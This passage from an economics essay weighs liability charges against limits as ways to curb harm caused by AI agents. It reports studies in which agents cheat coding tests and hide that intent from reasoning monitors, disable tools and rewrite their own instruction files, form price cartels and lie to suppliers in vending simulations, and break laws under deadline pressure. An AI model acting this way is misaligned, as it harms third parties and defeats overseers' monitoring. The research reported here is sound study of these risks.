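In all of these industries, liability and insurance worked alongside direct limits on what firms could do. Federal rules set technical standards for fuel tanks, Texas could shut down production at a site that broke its rules, and robotaxis in California need permits. The studies therefore measure what a charge adds to such limits and provide little evidence about how well a charge would work in place of them.

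The clearest successes, with fuel tanks and oil wells, share four conditions that AI agents meet only in part.

| Condition | Fuel tanks and oil wells | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | Detectors and soil tests reveal leaks, and an unplugged well stays where it is | Likely for a deleted file, unlikely for a lost place on a waitlist |
| The victim or the state knows who caused it | Public records identify the owner | Often only if the operator keeps logs and shares them |
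| Someone can pay | The law required insurance, a state fund or a bond | Large developers can pay for most harms, but many operators can't |
| Similar losses recur | Thousands of tanks leaked in much the same way | Small errors recur, but new models may make different ones |

Insurers can learn from past losses only if future losses have similar causes. An old steel tank corroded in much the same way in 1995 as in 1985, so insurers could learn from earlier leaks. The causes of harm by AI agents, however, may change with each new model.

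Tank owners also knew what to buy, since double-walled and fibreglass tanks were already on the market. An operator can likewise buy a check on who owns a file before an agent deletes it, but nobody sells a dependable fix for agents that abandon their tasks and attack another company.

The agents that come closest to meeting all four conditions do one routine kind of work for a solvent company that logs every action. An agent that clears files from shared servers could be one of them, if the other firms can see the logs and the law lets them claim for lost data. The gym assistant met hardly any of the conditions, because the stranger had little chance of noticing what had happened or finding out who was responsible. In the Hugging Face attack, the culprit was known and could pay, but an insurer would have had no earlier attacks of that kind on which to base a premium.

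## Does a charge on the operator change what the agent does?

A petrol station owner who wanted a lower insurance premium could dig up the old tank and install a new one. Operators of AI agents usually can't replace the part that causes the harm, because a developer trained the model and they only pay to use it. Whether a charge on operators changes what the agent does therefore depends on what else they can change.

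### What can an operator change?

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) divides control over an agent between the model's supplier and the agent's owner. The supplier shapes the model through training and built-in limits. The owner writes the agent's instructions, grants permissions and sets up the system it runs on. An operator can also switch to another model or watch the agent more closely.

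| Control | Who usually has it | What a charge might lead them to do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Lower the reward for actions that harm strangers |
| Choice of model | Operator | Pay more for a model that does less harm |
| Instructions | Operator | Tell the agent not to cancel other people's bookings |
| Permissions | Operator | Remove the agent's ability to cancel bookings |
| Monitoring | Both | Have a person or another program check risky actions |

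Normally only the developer can change the reward. An operator with an open-weight model could retrain it, but someone running a booking agent is unlikely to have the skills or the data. A small customer also probably couldn't persuade a developer to change how it trains the model, which is another reason to make developers liable.

The operator's own controls are not fully dependable either. Shapira and colleagues gave agents email accounts and almost unrestricted control of virtual machines, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the program Andrew used, with Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 as the model. Some obeyed people who were not their owners. One agent that was supposed to keep a secret had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email client without properly checking that the secret was gone. The agents could also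 rewrite the files that held their instructions. The researchers were looking for failures, so their eleven cases don't show how common failures are. The agents also resisted some attempts, such as a request to help forge an email.

### Late bills and rough measures

Suppose an agent causes a $5,000 loss and victims trace one in five such losses. The operator's expected liability is then $1,000. If victims collect six years later, about as long as the Tesla verdict took, and the operator can earn 10 per cent a year on his money, the liability costs him only about $560 in today's money. He would not spend $600 on a precaution that prevented the whole loss. Courts sometimes add interest, which reduces the effect of the delay, and an annual premium or a fee in advance avoids it.

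Delay also prevents developers from using the charge in training. Developers replace their models within months, so a judgment in 2032 would come too late to change a model from 2026. It could only make the developer more careful with later models. A developer that wants to penalise harm during training needs a penalty figure for each action almost immediately, long before a victim could sue. It has to use a substitute for the court's judgment, such as a grader's opinion, a complaint or an automated check, and training then teaches the agent to do well on that substitute.

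Some harms have no substitute measure because nobody thought of them. A developer might penalise a model for deleting other firms' files but never consider people losing their places on a gym waitlist. A capable model may apply what it learned about files to waitlists, but an operator who will be charged for the harm can't count on that.

### A price on harm and a limit on harm

Even if a charge reached the agent's reward intact, it would act as a price, which differs from a limit. Let *π* be the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. Let *R(π)* be the average benefit to the user and *H(π)* the average harm to third parties. An agent that pays for harm maximises

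*R(π) − λ · H(π)*

where *λ* is the price of a dollar of harm. Pigou's rule sets *λ* at 1, if both quantities are in dollars. An agent with a limit on harm instead solves

*maximise R(π), subject to H(π) ≤ d*

where *d* is the most harm it may cause on average.

Suppose an agent does 100 jobs a month and can take a shortcut on each one. A shortcut costs a stranger $5 on average and saves the user between $0 and $10, spread evenly across the jobs. If each $1 of harm is priced at $1, the agent takes the 50 shortcuts that save more than $5, which cause $250 of harm. An agent that maximised savings while causing no more than $250 of harm would take the same 50.

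The price and the limit match because an extra dollar of permitted harm is worth about a dollar to the user. If the limit rose by $5, the agent could take one more shortcut, and the best one left saves almost $5. Economists call the value of that extra dollar the limit's *shadow price*. If the limit were only $100, the agent would take the 20 best shortcuts, and the next one would save about $8. The shadow price would then be $8 divided by $5, or 1.6, and an agent charged $1.60 per dollar of harm would choose the same 20.

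In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that such a price exists much more generally. Write *P(d)* for the largest benefit the agent can achieve under the limit *d*. An agent can mix two policies and get any average of their results, so each further loosening of the limit adds no more than the one before. The slope of *P* at a given limit is then the price that matches it:

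*λ = dP/dd*

The proof requires that all rewards are bounded and that at least one policy keeps harm strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).

But the matching price does not always lead to the right behaviour. Suppose every shortcut saves exactly $3 and the limit is $200, so the agent should take 40 shortcuts. The shadow price is $3 divided by $5, or 0.6. At that price the penalty cancels the saving, so the agent has no reason to prefer 40 shortcuts to none or to 100. At a slightly lower price it takes all 100, and at a slightly higher one it takes none. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places and as much of the rest as possible in another. No fixed set of weights ensures that it does.

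Their solution is to keep changing the price while the agent works. In terms of harm, the rule is

*new λ = max(0, λ + η · (harm in the last period − d))*

where *η* sets how quickly the price moves. The price rises after a period with too much harm and falls after one with little. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent then meets its limits in the long run and comes close to the best possible reward. But someone has to measure the harm in each period, and damages that arrive six years later can't do that job.

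Neither formula rules out any action completely. Suppose the agent can gain its user $10,000 by causing a stranger a $5,000 loss. At a price of 1, the action is still worth $5,000 after the charge, so the agent does it. A correct price is supposed to allow this, because the gain is larger than the harm. A price above 2 would prevent this action, but preventing the same harm for a gain of $20,000 would take a price above 4. Prices this high would also stop the agent from doing many useful things that carry a small risk.

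A limit on average harm has the same gap. If the agent may cause up to $50 of harm per task on average, it can cause a $5,000 loss on one task in a hundred, and it will pick the tasks where it gains most from doing so. A limit of zero would rule that out, along with most useful work, since almost every action carries some risk to somebody. Slater's condition also fails at a limit of zero, because no policy can cause less than zero harm, so the theorem no longer guarantees a matching price. If an act should need the victim's consent, somebody has to remove it from the agent's available actions, as an operator does by withholding a permission.

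### The incentive to avoid detection

Some harm goes undetected, so an operator can reduce the charges he expects to pay by avoiding detection as well as by preventing harm. If damages are $5,000 and the chance of detection is one in five, he expects to pay $1,000. He could spend $100 to halve the chance of detection, which would lower the expected charge to $500. A precaution that halved the harm would lower it by the same amount and would also reduce strangers' losses by $2,500. But if the precaution costs more than $100, avoiding detection is cheaper for him.

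Multiplying damages to make up for untraced harm makes this worse unless someone else controls the records. If a court awards $25,000 because only one harm in five comes to light, the same $100 saves the operator $2,500.

Training can create the same incentive in the agent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, summarises a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues on agents that cheated at coding tasks. A monitor that read the agents' written reasoning could detect the cheating. Once the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, heavily trained agents went on cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found in 2026 that concealment can also arise when training penalises only an agent's final actions, and that the concealment carries over to new tasks. A developer can keep a monitor reliable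 by using it only for checks and not in the reward, but then training no longer penalises the agent for the conduct the monitor detects.

How much an agent gains by staying below the detection threshold also depends on whether the penalty rises gradually or applies all at once. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) simulates an online marketplace in which merchants run by language models lose reputation when customers complain. Since honest merchants also get some complaints, the rule forgives a certain number. One merchant had instructions to lie only as much as the forgiven range allowed. It lied 47 to 77 per cent of the time, far too often to stay within it, and lost its reputation. The harm score was 0.24 to 0.35 under a penalty that rose with every excess complaint, compared with 0.52 to 0.71 under one that applied only when complaints crossed a threshold.

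A merchant that calculated perfectly would have escaped punishment, but only by doing much less harm, with a score of about 0.02. This no longer holds when lies produce hardly more complaints than honest sales do, because complaints are then almost no evidence of lying, and penalties based on them stop deterring it. Harms that victims rarely notice, such as the lost place on the gym waitlist, come close to this case.

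### Putting the charge into the reward

Researchers have tested Pigou's idea most directly by writing a tax into the agents' rewards. In an early related study, *The AI Economist* (2022), Stephan Zheng and colleagues trained a planner to set income taxes in a simulated economy while its workers learned to respond. Hua, Gao and colleagues used a similar two-level design in *LOPT* (2023) to tax external costs.

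The measure of an agent's external cost is the total reward of all agents when everyone acts as well as possible, minus the total when that agent does something else and the others act as before. A central planner learns tax rates and allowances that approximate this difference by trying to maximize the total reward.

One test is a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, one agent can leave through a door and earn 10 points, but only if the other pulls a lever and loses 1 point. Agents that learned only from their own rewards failed completely, and tended to stay where they were or wait at the door for someone else to pull the lever. When the planner taxed the agent that escaped and paid the one that pulled the lever, the agents learned to finish in a single step.

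In a harder game, five agents earn points by picking apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans up the waste. The planner taxed the pickers heavily and paid the cleaners. One agent then cleaned full-time, two picked full-time and two did some of each.

So a price on harm can change what agents do if it is included in their reward. The planner in these games had data on every action and its effect on every agent, and it changed the rewards immediately, which no court or tax office can do. It also counted only the rewards of agents in the game, so it would have left out harm to bystanders, who are most of the people agents harm in the real world.

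### When harm is missing from the reward

Other experiments show what agents do when nobody charges for harm. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the more popular message. In one version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

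After the second kind of training, Meta's Llama model beat its untrained version in 55.9 per cent of sales contests. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. On social media, disinformation from Alibaba's Qwen model rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts, while Llama's fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. Harmful content increased in most of the other comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The proportional increases were often large (Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled), but most of the rates remained low.

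Training Llama produced about six more sales per 100 pitches and about one more false pitch per 300. If each sale earned the seller $10, the charge would have to be roughly $185 per false pitch to make the training unprofitable. A customer misled about a $50 gadget probably loses less than that, so a charge equal to the customer's loss would not make the seller abandon the training. It might make the seller check its pitches, though. With 26 false pitches in every 1,000 and damages of $50 for each, a check that caught them all would be worth up to $1.30 a pitch if customers always sued.

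More capable models have also deceived others without being specially trained to win customers. *Vending-Bench* (2025) introduced a simulated vending machine business to test whether agents can do simple work reliably over long periods. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has since used the simulation to watch how models pursue profit. According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, several earlier Claude models formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these behaviours, Opus 4.8 showed only price fixing, and less often.

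The improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. The model also lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival offer. In another case, it planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer so it could dictate the competitor's prices.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 later ended a simulated year with a record average balance of $11,182. The model invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. In that contest, which Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) also covers, the agents could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, and Opus 5 broke cooperative agreements with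 its rivals.

An operator who compared these models only by their final balances would choose Opus 5. Liability for unpaid refunds and price-fixing might lead him to switch models, which is much easier for him than retraining one. But he would need to know how each model behaves, which he can't learn from a balance sheet.

### Telling the agent about the fine

An operator could also tell the agent about the charge and let the agent weigh it. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested this in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* with twelve language models acting as a company's purchasing assistant. A worker asked the assistant to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation covered the purchase. The cheapest supplier with the right certificate charged $5,200, while one without it charged $2,800.

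The researchers varied the size of the fine and how they described the law. Some instructions ordered the agent to use certified suppliers, while others said only that the state had passed a regulation. The small fine was $2,400, with an audit "unlikely but possible". If that means about a one-in-five chance of an audit, the expected fine was $480, far below the $2,400 extra cost of obeying.

These are the percentages of runs in which five of the models chose a certified supplier:

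| Model | Command, no fine mentioned | Command, small fine | Statement, no fine mentioned | Statement, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 71 | 20 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 40 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100 | 100 | 81 | 50 |

Mentioning a small fine made some models much less likely to obey. Gemini's compliance returned to 100 per cent when it was given a command and told of a large fine that was likely to be enforced. Okamoto and colleagues compare the effect of the small fine to a study of Israeli day-care centres by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), in which a small fine for collecting children late led more parents to come late. The fine seemed to turn an obligation into a service that parents could buy.

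An operator who writes the amount of a charge into the agent's instructions could therefore get more of the harm he is charged for. For models like Gemini, Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the amount out. The operator should do the calculation himself and give the agent a rule.

Whether the agents behaved badly depends on what the fine is for. If $480 were a harm-based fee equal to the expected damage, saving $2,400 by paying it would be the right choice. But the law in the experiment required certification whatever the cost, so the agents were treating a penalty for breaking the law as a fee for skipping certification.

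Each condition had only 25 runs, so a single percentage could easily be off by ten points. Still, across all combinations of wording and fine, the least compliant model obeyed 43.5 per cent of the time and the most compliant 89.5 per cent. Neither standard safety tests nor the developers' accounts of their training predicted which models would obey.

Ordinary workplace pressure often mattered more than the fine. When the instructions stated the law neutrally with a small fine and the worker mentioned an urgent deadline, none of the twelve models obeyed the law in more than 9 per cent of runs. Adding an order to follow all laws whatever the user asked brought only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, back to 100 per cent. Even if an operator wants to avoid liability, its agent may still break the law when an employee is in a hurry.

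Fines that an agent actually pays have also had mixed effects. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a game in which two or three agents set prices while another language model fines them for collusion. The fines generally had little effect, and with some instructions they had none. They came to a few per cent of profits, so collusion may have remained profitable. Syrnikov and colleagues found larger improvements in a related game where firms choose how much to produce, although profits also stayed above the competitive level.

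*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested language models in a game where players could contribute tokens to a common fund and pay to punish others. When people play this game, the chance to punish raises contributions in the last round by about twelve tokens. It lowered the models' contributions slightly, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Punishment deters an agent only if the agent connects it with the action that caused it, and the models did not seem to use what had happened in earlier rounds. The models were fairly small, and a more capable one might make the connection.

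### Can punishing one agent deter the others?

Courts hope that a large award against one company will make other companies careful, and the agents in the purchasing experiment responded in a similar way. When they learned that another company had been fined, Grok's compliance under the small fine rose from 8 to 92 per cent and Gemini's rose from 12 to 80 per cent.

Vaid's 17 experiments, which used about 20,000 agents and six leading models, suggest the opposite. The agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and could not be passed without cheating. They were told not to cheat. In one experiment, 7 per cent of the agents that worked alone cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

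Rejecting cheats did much less than one might expect to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents could see the cheats in the team's records, where nearly all were marked as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw one also cheated.

The two results probably differ because of what the agents learned from the example. The purchasing agents already knew how to break the law, and they learned from news of another company's fine that enforcement was real. Vaid's agents saw a rejection next to working code for passing the test. Vaid's agents also had no honest way to pass, while the purchasing agents could always pay more for a certified supplier. An agent loses nothing when it is rejected, so a rejection is a weak substitute for a fine.

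Honest warnings worked better than rejection. When a teammate cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One message pointing out the faulty test and the rule cut this to 12, and two messages cut it to 2. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 attempts and reported the faulty test every time. An operator with many agents could have some of them post warnings and could choose a model that doesn't copy other agents' cheating. But Vaid planted the first cheat in most of his experiments and tested only programming, so he can't say how often such cheating starts or spreads in other work.

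### Building the limit into the agent

The alternative to charging for harm is to train or design the agent to avoid it. One approach is a *side-effect penalty*, which discourages an agent from changing the world more than its task requires. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a version in *Conservative Agency* (2020). The agent considers a set of other goals that it might have had, and loses reward when an action changes how well it could achieve them. For *n* such goals, the reward can take the form

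*R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|*

Here *R(s, a)* is the ordinary reward for action *a* in situation *s*. *Qᵢ(s, a)* is how well the agent could pursue goal *i* after that action, and *Qᵢ(s, nothing)* is how well it could after doing nothing.

Deleting a file makes every goal that needs the file harder to achieve, so the agent is penalised even if nobody thought to price that harm. But the formula measures the effect on the agent's own options, not the stranger's loss, so moving someone down a waitlist might barely change the penalty. It also penalises helpful changes as well as harmful ones. Turner and colleagues tested the idea in small grid games, where these values are much easier to calculate than for an agent on the open internet. Since *λ* is finite, a large enough reward still outweighs the penalty.

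Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose a firmer limit in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that developers should design agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when the user or operator tells them to. They worry about an agent so loyal that it would commit crimes for its principal, as a henchman would. They suggest the law could give AI agents duties without treating them as people or giving them rights.

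A law-following agent would obey even laws that are hard to enforce, because its compliance doesn't depend on a victim suing. It might have prevented the gym incident at an early stage, because exploiting a security flaw to get round a booking limit is probably unlawful. But many actions that impose external costs are legal. An agent that slows down a small retailer's website may break no law, so the retailer would still need a charge on the operator or a bargain with it. Whether an act is unlawful also often depends on what someone knew or intended, and courts would have to decide what that means for a program.

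The purchasing experiment suggests that telling a model to obey the law is not enough to make it do so. Most of the twelve models broke the law under deadline pressure, even when directly ordered to follow it regardless of the user's request. Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's tests is more encouraging, although the rule there was an instruction about tests rather than a law.

Supporters of liability have a good argument that a charge can change what an agent does even if the agent doesn't take the charge into account. An operator who has to pay for harm has a reason to buy an agent with built-in limits, and a developer who has to pay has a reason to make one.

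Whether a charge on the operator changes what the agent does depends on how much of the harm the operator expects to pay for. Suppose a law-following agent earns him $1,000 a month less than an unrestricted one, because it turns down some profitable shortcuts, but causes $3,000 a month less harm. If he has to pay for all the harm, switching to the law-following agent leaves him $2,000 a month better off. If victims trace only one harm in five to him, switching saves him $600 a month in damages, which is less than the $1,000 he would lose, so he keeps the unrestricted agent. He switches only if he expects to pay for more than a third of the harm.

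It is uncertain how much income an operator would give up by using a restrained agent. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors in the vending simulation but performed worse. It also did poorly on an unrelated test, so its restraint may not have been the cause. If developers can make restrained agents that earn nearly as much as unrestricted ones, even a weak charge could get operators to choose them. If the restrained agent earned $100 a month less, rather than $1,000 less, the operator would switch even if he expected to pay for just one harm in thirty.

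## What happens when the harm is spread thinly over many people?

Even a weak charge can get an operator to choose a restrained agent, but when each victim loses very little, the operator can often expect no charge. Suppose an operator's agents ask a million tradespeople for quotes on jobs that its users don't seriously plan to order. Answering takes each tradesperson five minutes, worth $2, so the total loss is $2 million. For $100,000, the operator could have its agents first check whether the user is serious, which would prevent nine-tenths of the loss. But filing even a small claim in California costs at least $30, so no tradesperson would file one to recover $2. The operator therefore pays nothing for the harm and saves $100,000 by skipping the check.

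Small stakes are only one of three obstacles, so cheaper courts would not solve this on their own. A plumber who gets several such enquiries a week, each in the name of a different user, can't tell which operator's agents sent them. Even if he found out, the five minutes he lost would be purely economic loss, which negligence law generally doesn't compensate.

### What lawsuits and fines can repair

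Each of the main legal remedies deals with some of these obstacles and leaves others in place.

| Remedy | Stakes too small to sue over | Harm nobody can trace | Loss the law doesn't recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class action | Adds the claims together | Little help | No help |
| Damages fixed by statute | Make a single claim worth bringing | No help | Can create a right to claim |
| Suit or fine by the state | No victim has to sue | Investigators can demand records | Works if the law forbids the conduct |
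| Market-share liability | No help | Splits the bill among the likely sources | No help |

In a class action, one person sues on behalf of everyone with the same kind of claim. A lawyer who would not take a $2 case may take a $2 million one for a share of the proceeds. The deterrent is the amount the operator pays, which can be far less than the harm. The Federal Trade Commission found in *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) that on average, weighted by the size of the case, only about 4 per cent of those notified of a settlement claimed. If 4 per cent of the tradespeople claimed their $2 and the operator kept the rest, it would pay them $80,000, less than the precaution costs. A court can prevent this by making the operator give the unclaimed money to someone else, such as a charity.

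American companies often use contract terms to block class actions by their own customers. The Supreme Court upheld this practice in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over about $30 of sales tax. Most third parties have signed no contract with the operator, so they are better placed than its customers to bring a class action. But a class action can't recover damages for harm that the law doesn't recognise. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court allowed damages for this only to the 1,853 whose reports the bureau had sent to other businesses.

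A legislature can give victims the right to claim a fixed sum. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, someone who gets an unlawful robocall can claim $500, and the federal regulator ruled in 2024 that the Act covers calls with AI-generated voices. A similar law for pointless enquiries would make a single claim worth bringing, but if all the tradespeople sued, the operator would owe $500 million for $2 million of harm. Illinois had a similar problem when the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe $17 billion for scanning its employees' fingerprints without proper consent, and the legislature then limited the damages. If one victim in 50 sued, the right sum would be $100, which is the $2 of harm to each victim divided by the probability of paying.

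A state attorney general can sue once on behalf of everybody and demand the operator's records. But these offices have the staff for only a few cases, and the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation, as in California's suit against OpenAI. At $2,500 per violation, the million enquiries could cost the operator from $2,500 to $2.5 billion.

*Market-share liability* addresses the tracing problem. Judith Sindell developed cancer after her mother took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made it, and she couldn't find out whose pills her mother had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's supreme court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share of sales unless it proved that it could not have made those pills.

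This exception could be useful in cases involving AI agents. An operator can normally reduce what it expects to pay by keeping poor logs, but under the *Sindell* rule it would need good logs to clear itself.

Dividing damages by sales makes sense only if everyone's product is about equally dangerous. DES pills were nearly identical, but in *Goldman v. Johns-Manville* (1987) Ohio's supreme court refused to apply the rule to asbestos products because those products differed too much. Agents differ at least as much. The rule also gives operators little reward for taking care. If ten operators send equal numbers of enquiries and split the damages equally, an operator that prevents $1 of harm saves itself 10 cents and its competitors 90. The rule does give each operator a reason to send fewer enquiries, since sending twice as many roughly doubles its share of the damages.

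*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers compensation funds, which can pay victims without working out which company was to blame. American vaccine makers pay for one through a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the dose protects against. A fund could help people whose losses are serious but untraceable. It would make no sense for losses of $2, because processing each payment would cost more than that. A flat levy also gives operators no reason to be careful.

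### The load on Wikimedia

Websites bear costs like these every day, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, has measured its own. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that the bandwidth used to download images and videos had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, largely because of programs collecting material for AI models. Bots accounted for about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic.

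Bots cost Wikimedia more than people do because they request different pages. When many people want the same article, Wikimedia can serve it cheaply from a copy in a data centre near them. Crawlers also request pages that hardly anyone opens, which have to come from the core data centre. Going by the two percentages, a bot's page view causes about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

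Readers usually don't notice. But when former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, so many people watched a long video of one of his debates that traffic doubled. Some of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Wikimedia keeps spare capacity for such surges, but crawlers had been using part of it. All three obstacles to a lawsuit were present: a reader lost a few seconds, no single crawler was responsible, and a court would not compensate anyone for a slow page.

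The effort of tracing the traffic adds to the harm. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation said that agents it believes OpenAI operated had made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of its Wikidata query service in May. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment (Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*). Half of outside queries timed out during the outage, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). The foundation complained of "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity", in a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). Small sites can't afford to investigate like this. Fortune (2026) reports that agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, and that outside researchers found them.

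Wikimedia has responded by offering the heaviest users contracts for a paid data service, Wikimedia Enterprise, and capping requests from everyone else. In November 2025, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales publicly urged Google, OpenAI and others to pay for the service instead of scraping, according to *Mining the commons*. *New global API rate limits* (Tweed, 2026) announced low limits on anonymous requests and higher ones for users who identify themselves, with an exemption for bots approved by Wikipedia's volunteers. About a third of requests came from unidentified programs at the time, so the limits are partly a way to get users to identify themselves.

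Coase's point about the retailer who could build a data feed also applies to Wikimedia, which might have avoided some of the load itself. A volunteer commenting on Mueller and colleagues' article pointed out that the foundation offers Wikipedia's text as a bulk download, which strains its servers much less than millions of separate requests, but had offered no bulk download of its media files for more than a decade. Mueller replied that crawlers also scrape material that Wikimedia already offers in bulk, because their owners prefer one tool that works on every site.

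### Bug reports and research papers

Other organisations have run short of people rather than bandwidth. The curl project, whose free program transfers data on billions of devices, began paying rewards for reports of security flaws in 2019. AI then made it easy to write convincing reports of flaws that didn't exist, and volunteers had to check each one. According to LWN, Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Anyone he banned could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only somewhat. He finally ended the rewards on 31 January 2026, as he had announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

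Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the junk reports had gone by April. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, the number of reports had doubled again, nearly all showed signs of AI help, and 15 to 16 per cent described real vulnerabilities. Ending the rewards probably helped, because a worthless report could no longer win money. But dozens of other projects saw the same improvement, which suggests that much of it came from better AI models. Curl's maintainers are still overloaded, now by good reports.

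In October 2026, arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month, after monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years. Submissions still rose that month, though they might have risen faster without the cap. The cap applies to each person rather than to the total, so 30,000 submitters could still send 60,000 papers a month. Co-authors can also avoid it by taking turns submitting.

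### Why not charge a fee?

Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities partly explains this preference for limits, because servers and volunteers cope well only until they reach capacity. But his cap fixes the total amount of harm, while Wikimedia and arXiv limit what each user may do and have to guess how many users there will be.

Practical problems probably matter more. Wikimedia would have to know whom to bill, and Petrillo and Müller point out in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that any robot can pretend to be another. Some pretend to be people, and heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that the foundation at first counted many disguised bots as human visitors. Wikimedia can't bill users who hide their identity, though limits on anonymous traffic still affect them somewhat. A single request also costs Wikimedia far less than collecting a payment for it would, though schemes such as Cloudflare's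 pay-per-crawl may change that.

A fee would also fall on people these organisations want to attract. Petrillo and Müller say that putting Wikipedia behind a wall would go against its mission. In *Death by a Thousand Slops* (2025), Stenberg considered a refundable fee for bug reports, but thought it hostile for an open project and had no system for collecting it. A fee on every report would also have charged people who sent good AI-assisted reports. More than a hundred of these had led to fixes in curl by the time the rewards ended, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

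A diffuse harm is easier to charge for when someone already meters and bills the activity that causes it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* recounts that households in part of Ohio were told to expect their electricity bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Few of them would sue over that, but the state's utility regulator now makes large data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

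### Making each message cost something

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed a way round the billing problem in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992). Before sending an email, the sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle that took a few seconds, and the recipient's computer could check the answer almost instantly. Someone writing to a friend wouldn't notice the delay, but someone sending a million emails would need a lot of computing power.

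Proof-of-work puzzles never became common in email. A recipient who insisted on puzzles would have lost mail from everyone whose software couldn't solve them, whereas spam filters worked without the sender's cooperation. Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004) that puzzles hard enough to make spam unprofitable would also stop many legitimate senders. Spammers could also solve the puzzles for free on hijacked computers.

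Computing is also far too cheap to match the cost of a person's time. If each puzzle takes ten seconds, a million messages require about 2,800 hours of computing. At 5 cents an hour, that costs $139, or about 0.014 cents per message. To match the $2 that each enquiry costs a tradesperson, each puzzle would have to take 40 hours.

Some websites now use such puzzles against AI crawlers, through programs like Anubis. The puzzles probably work mainly by filtering out the many crawlers that don't run the code a browser would. An agent that controls a real browser can solve them at almost no cost. EFF, a digital rights group, recommends that sites start by making each visit cheaper to serve, for example by storing ready-made copies of their pages.

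A deposit could separate pointless messages from useful ones better than a fee. Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash suggested in *An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication* (2004) that senders put up a deposit, which the recipient can keep if the message wasn't worth reading. A plumber would return a $2 deposit to someone with a real leak, but an operator that sent a million pointless enquiries could lose $2 million. Both would have to pay a fee of $2 per message. Some plumbers would keep every deposit, though they would risk losing customers. The scheme also needs every sender to have an account that can pay, which is easier to arrange for agents than it was for people in 2004.

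### Many agents doing the same thing

Sometimes no single operator makes any difference to the harm. Suppose a website can handle 1,000 requests a minute and a crash costs its owner $6,000. Fifteen operators each send 100 requests in the same minute, and the site crashes. If any one of them had stayed away, the other 1,400 requests would still have crashed it. A fee equal to the damage each operator added would therefore be zero.

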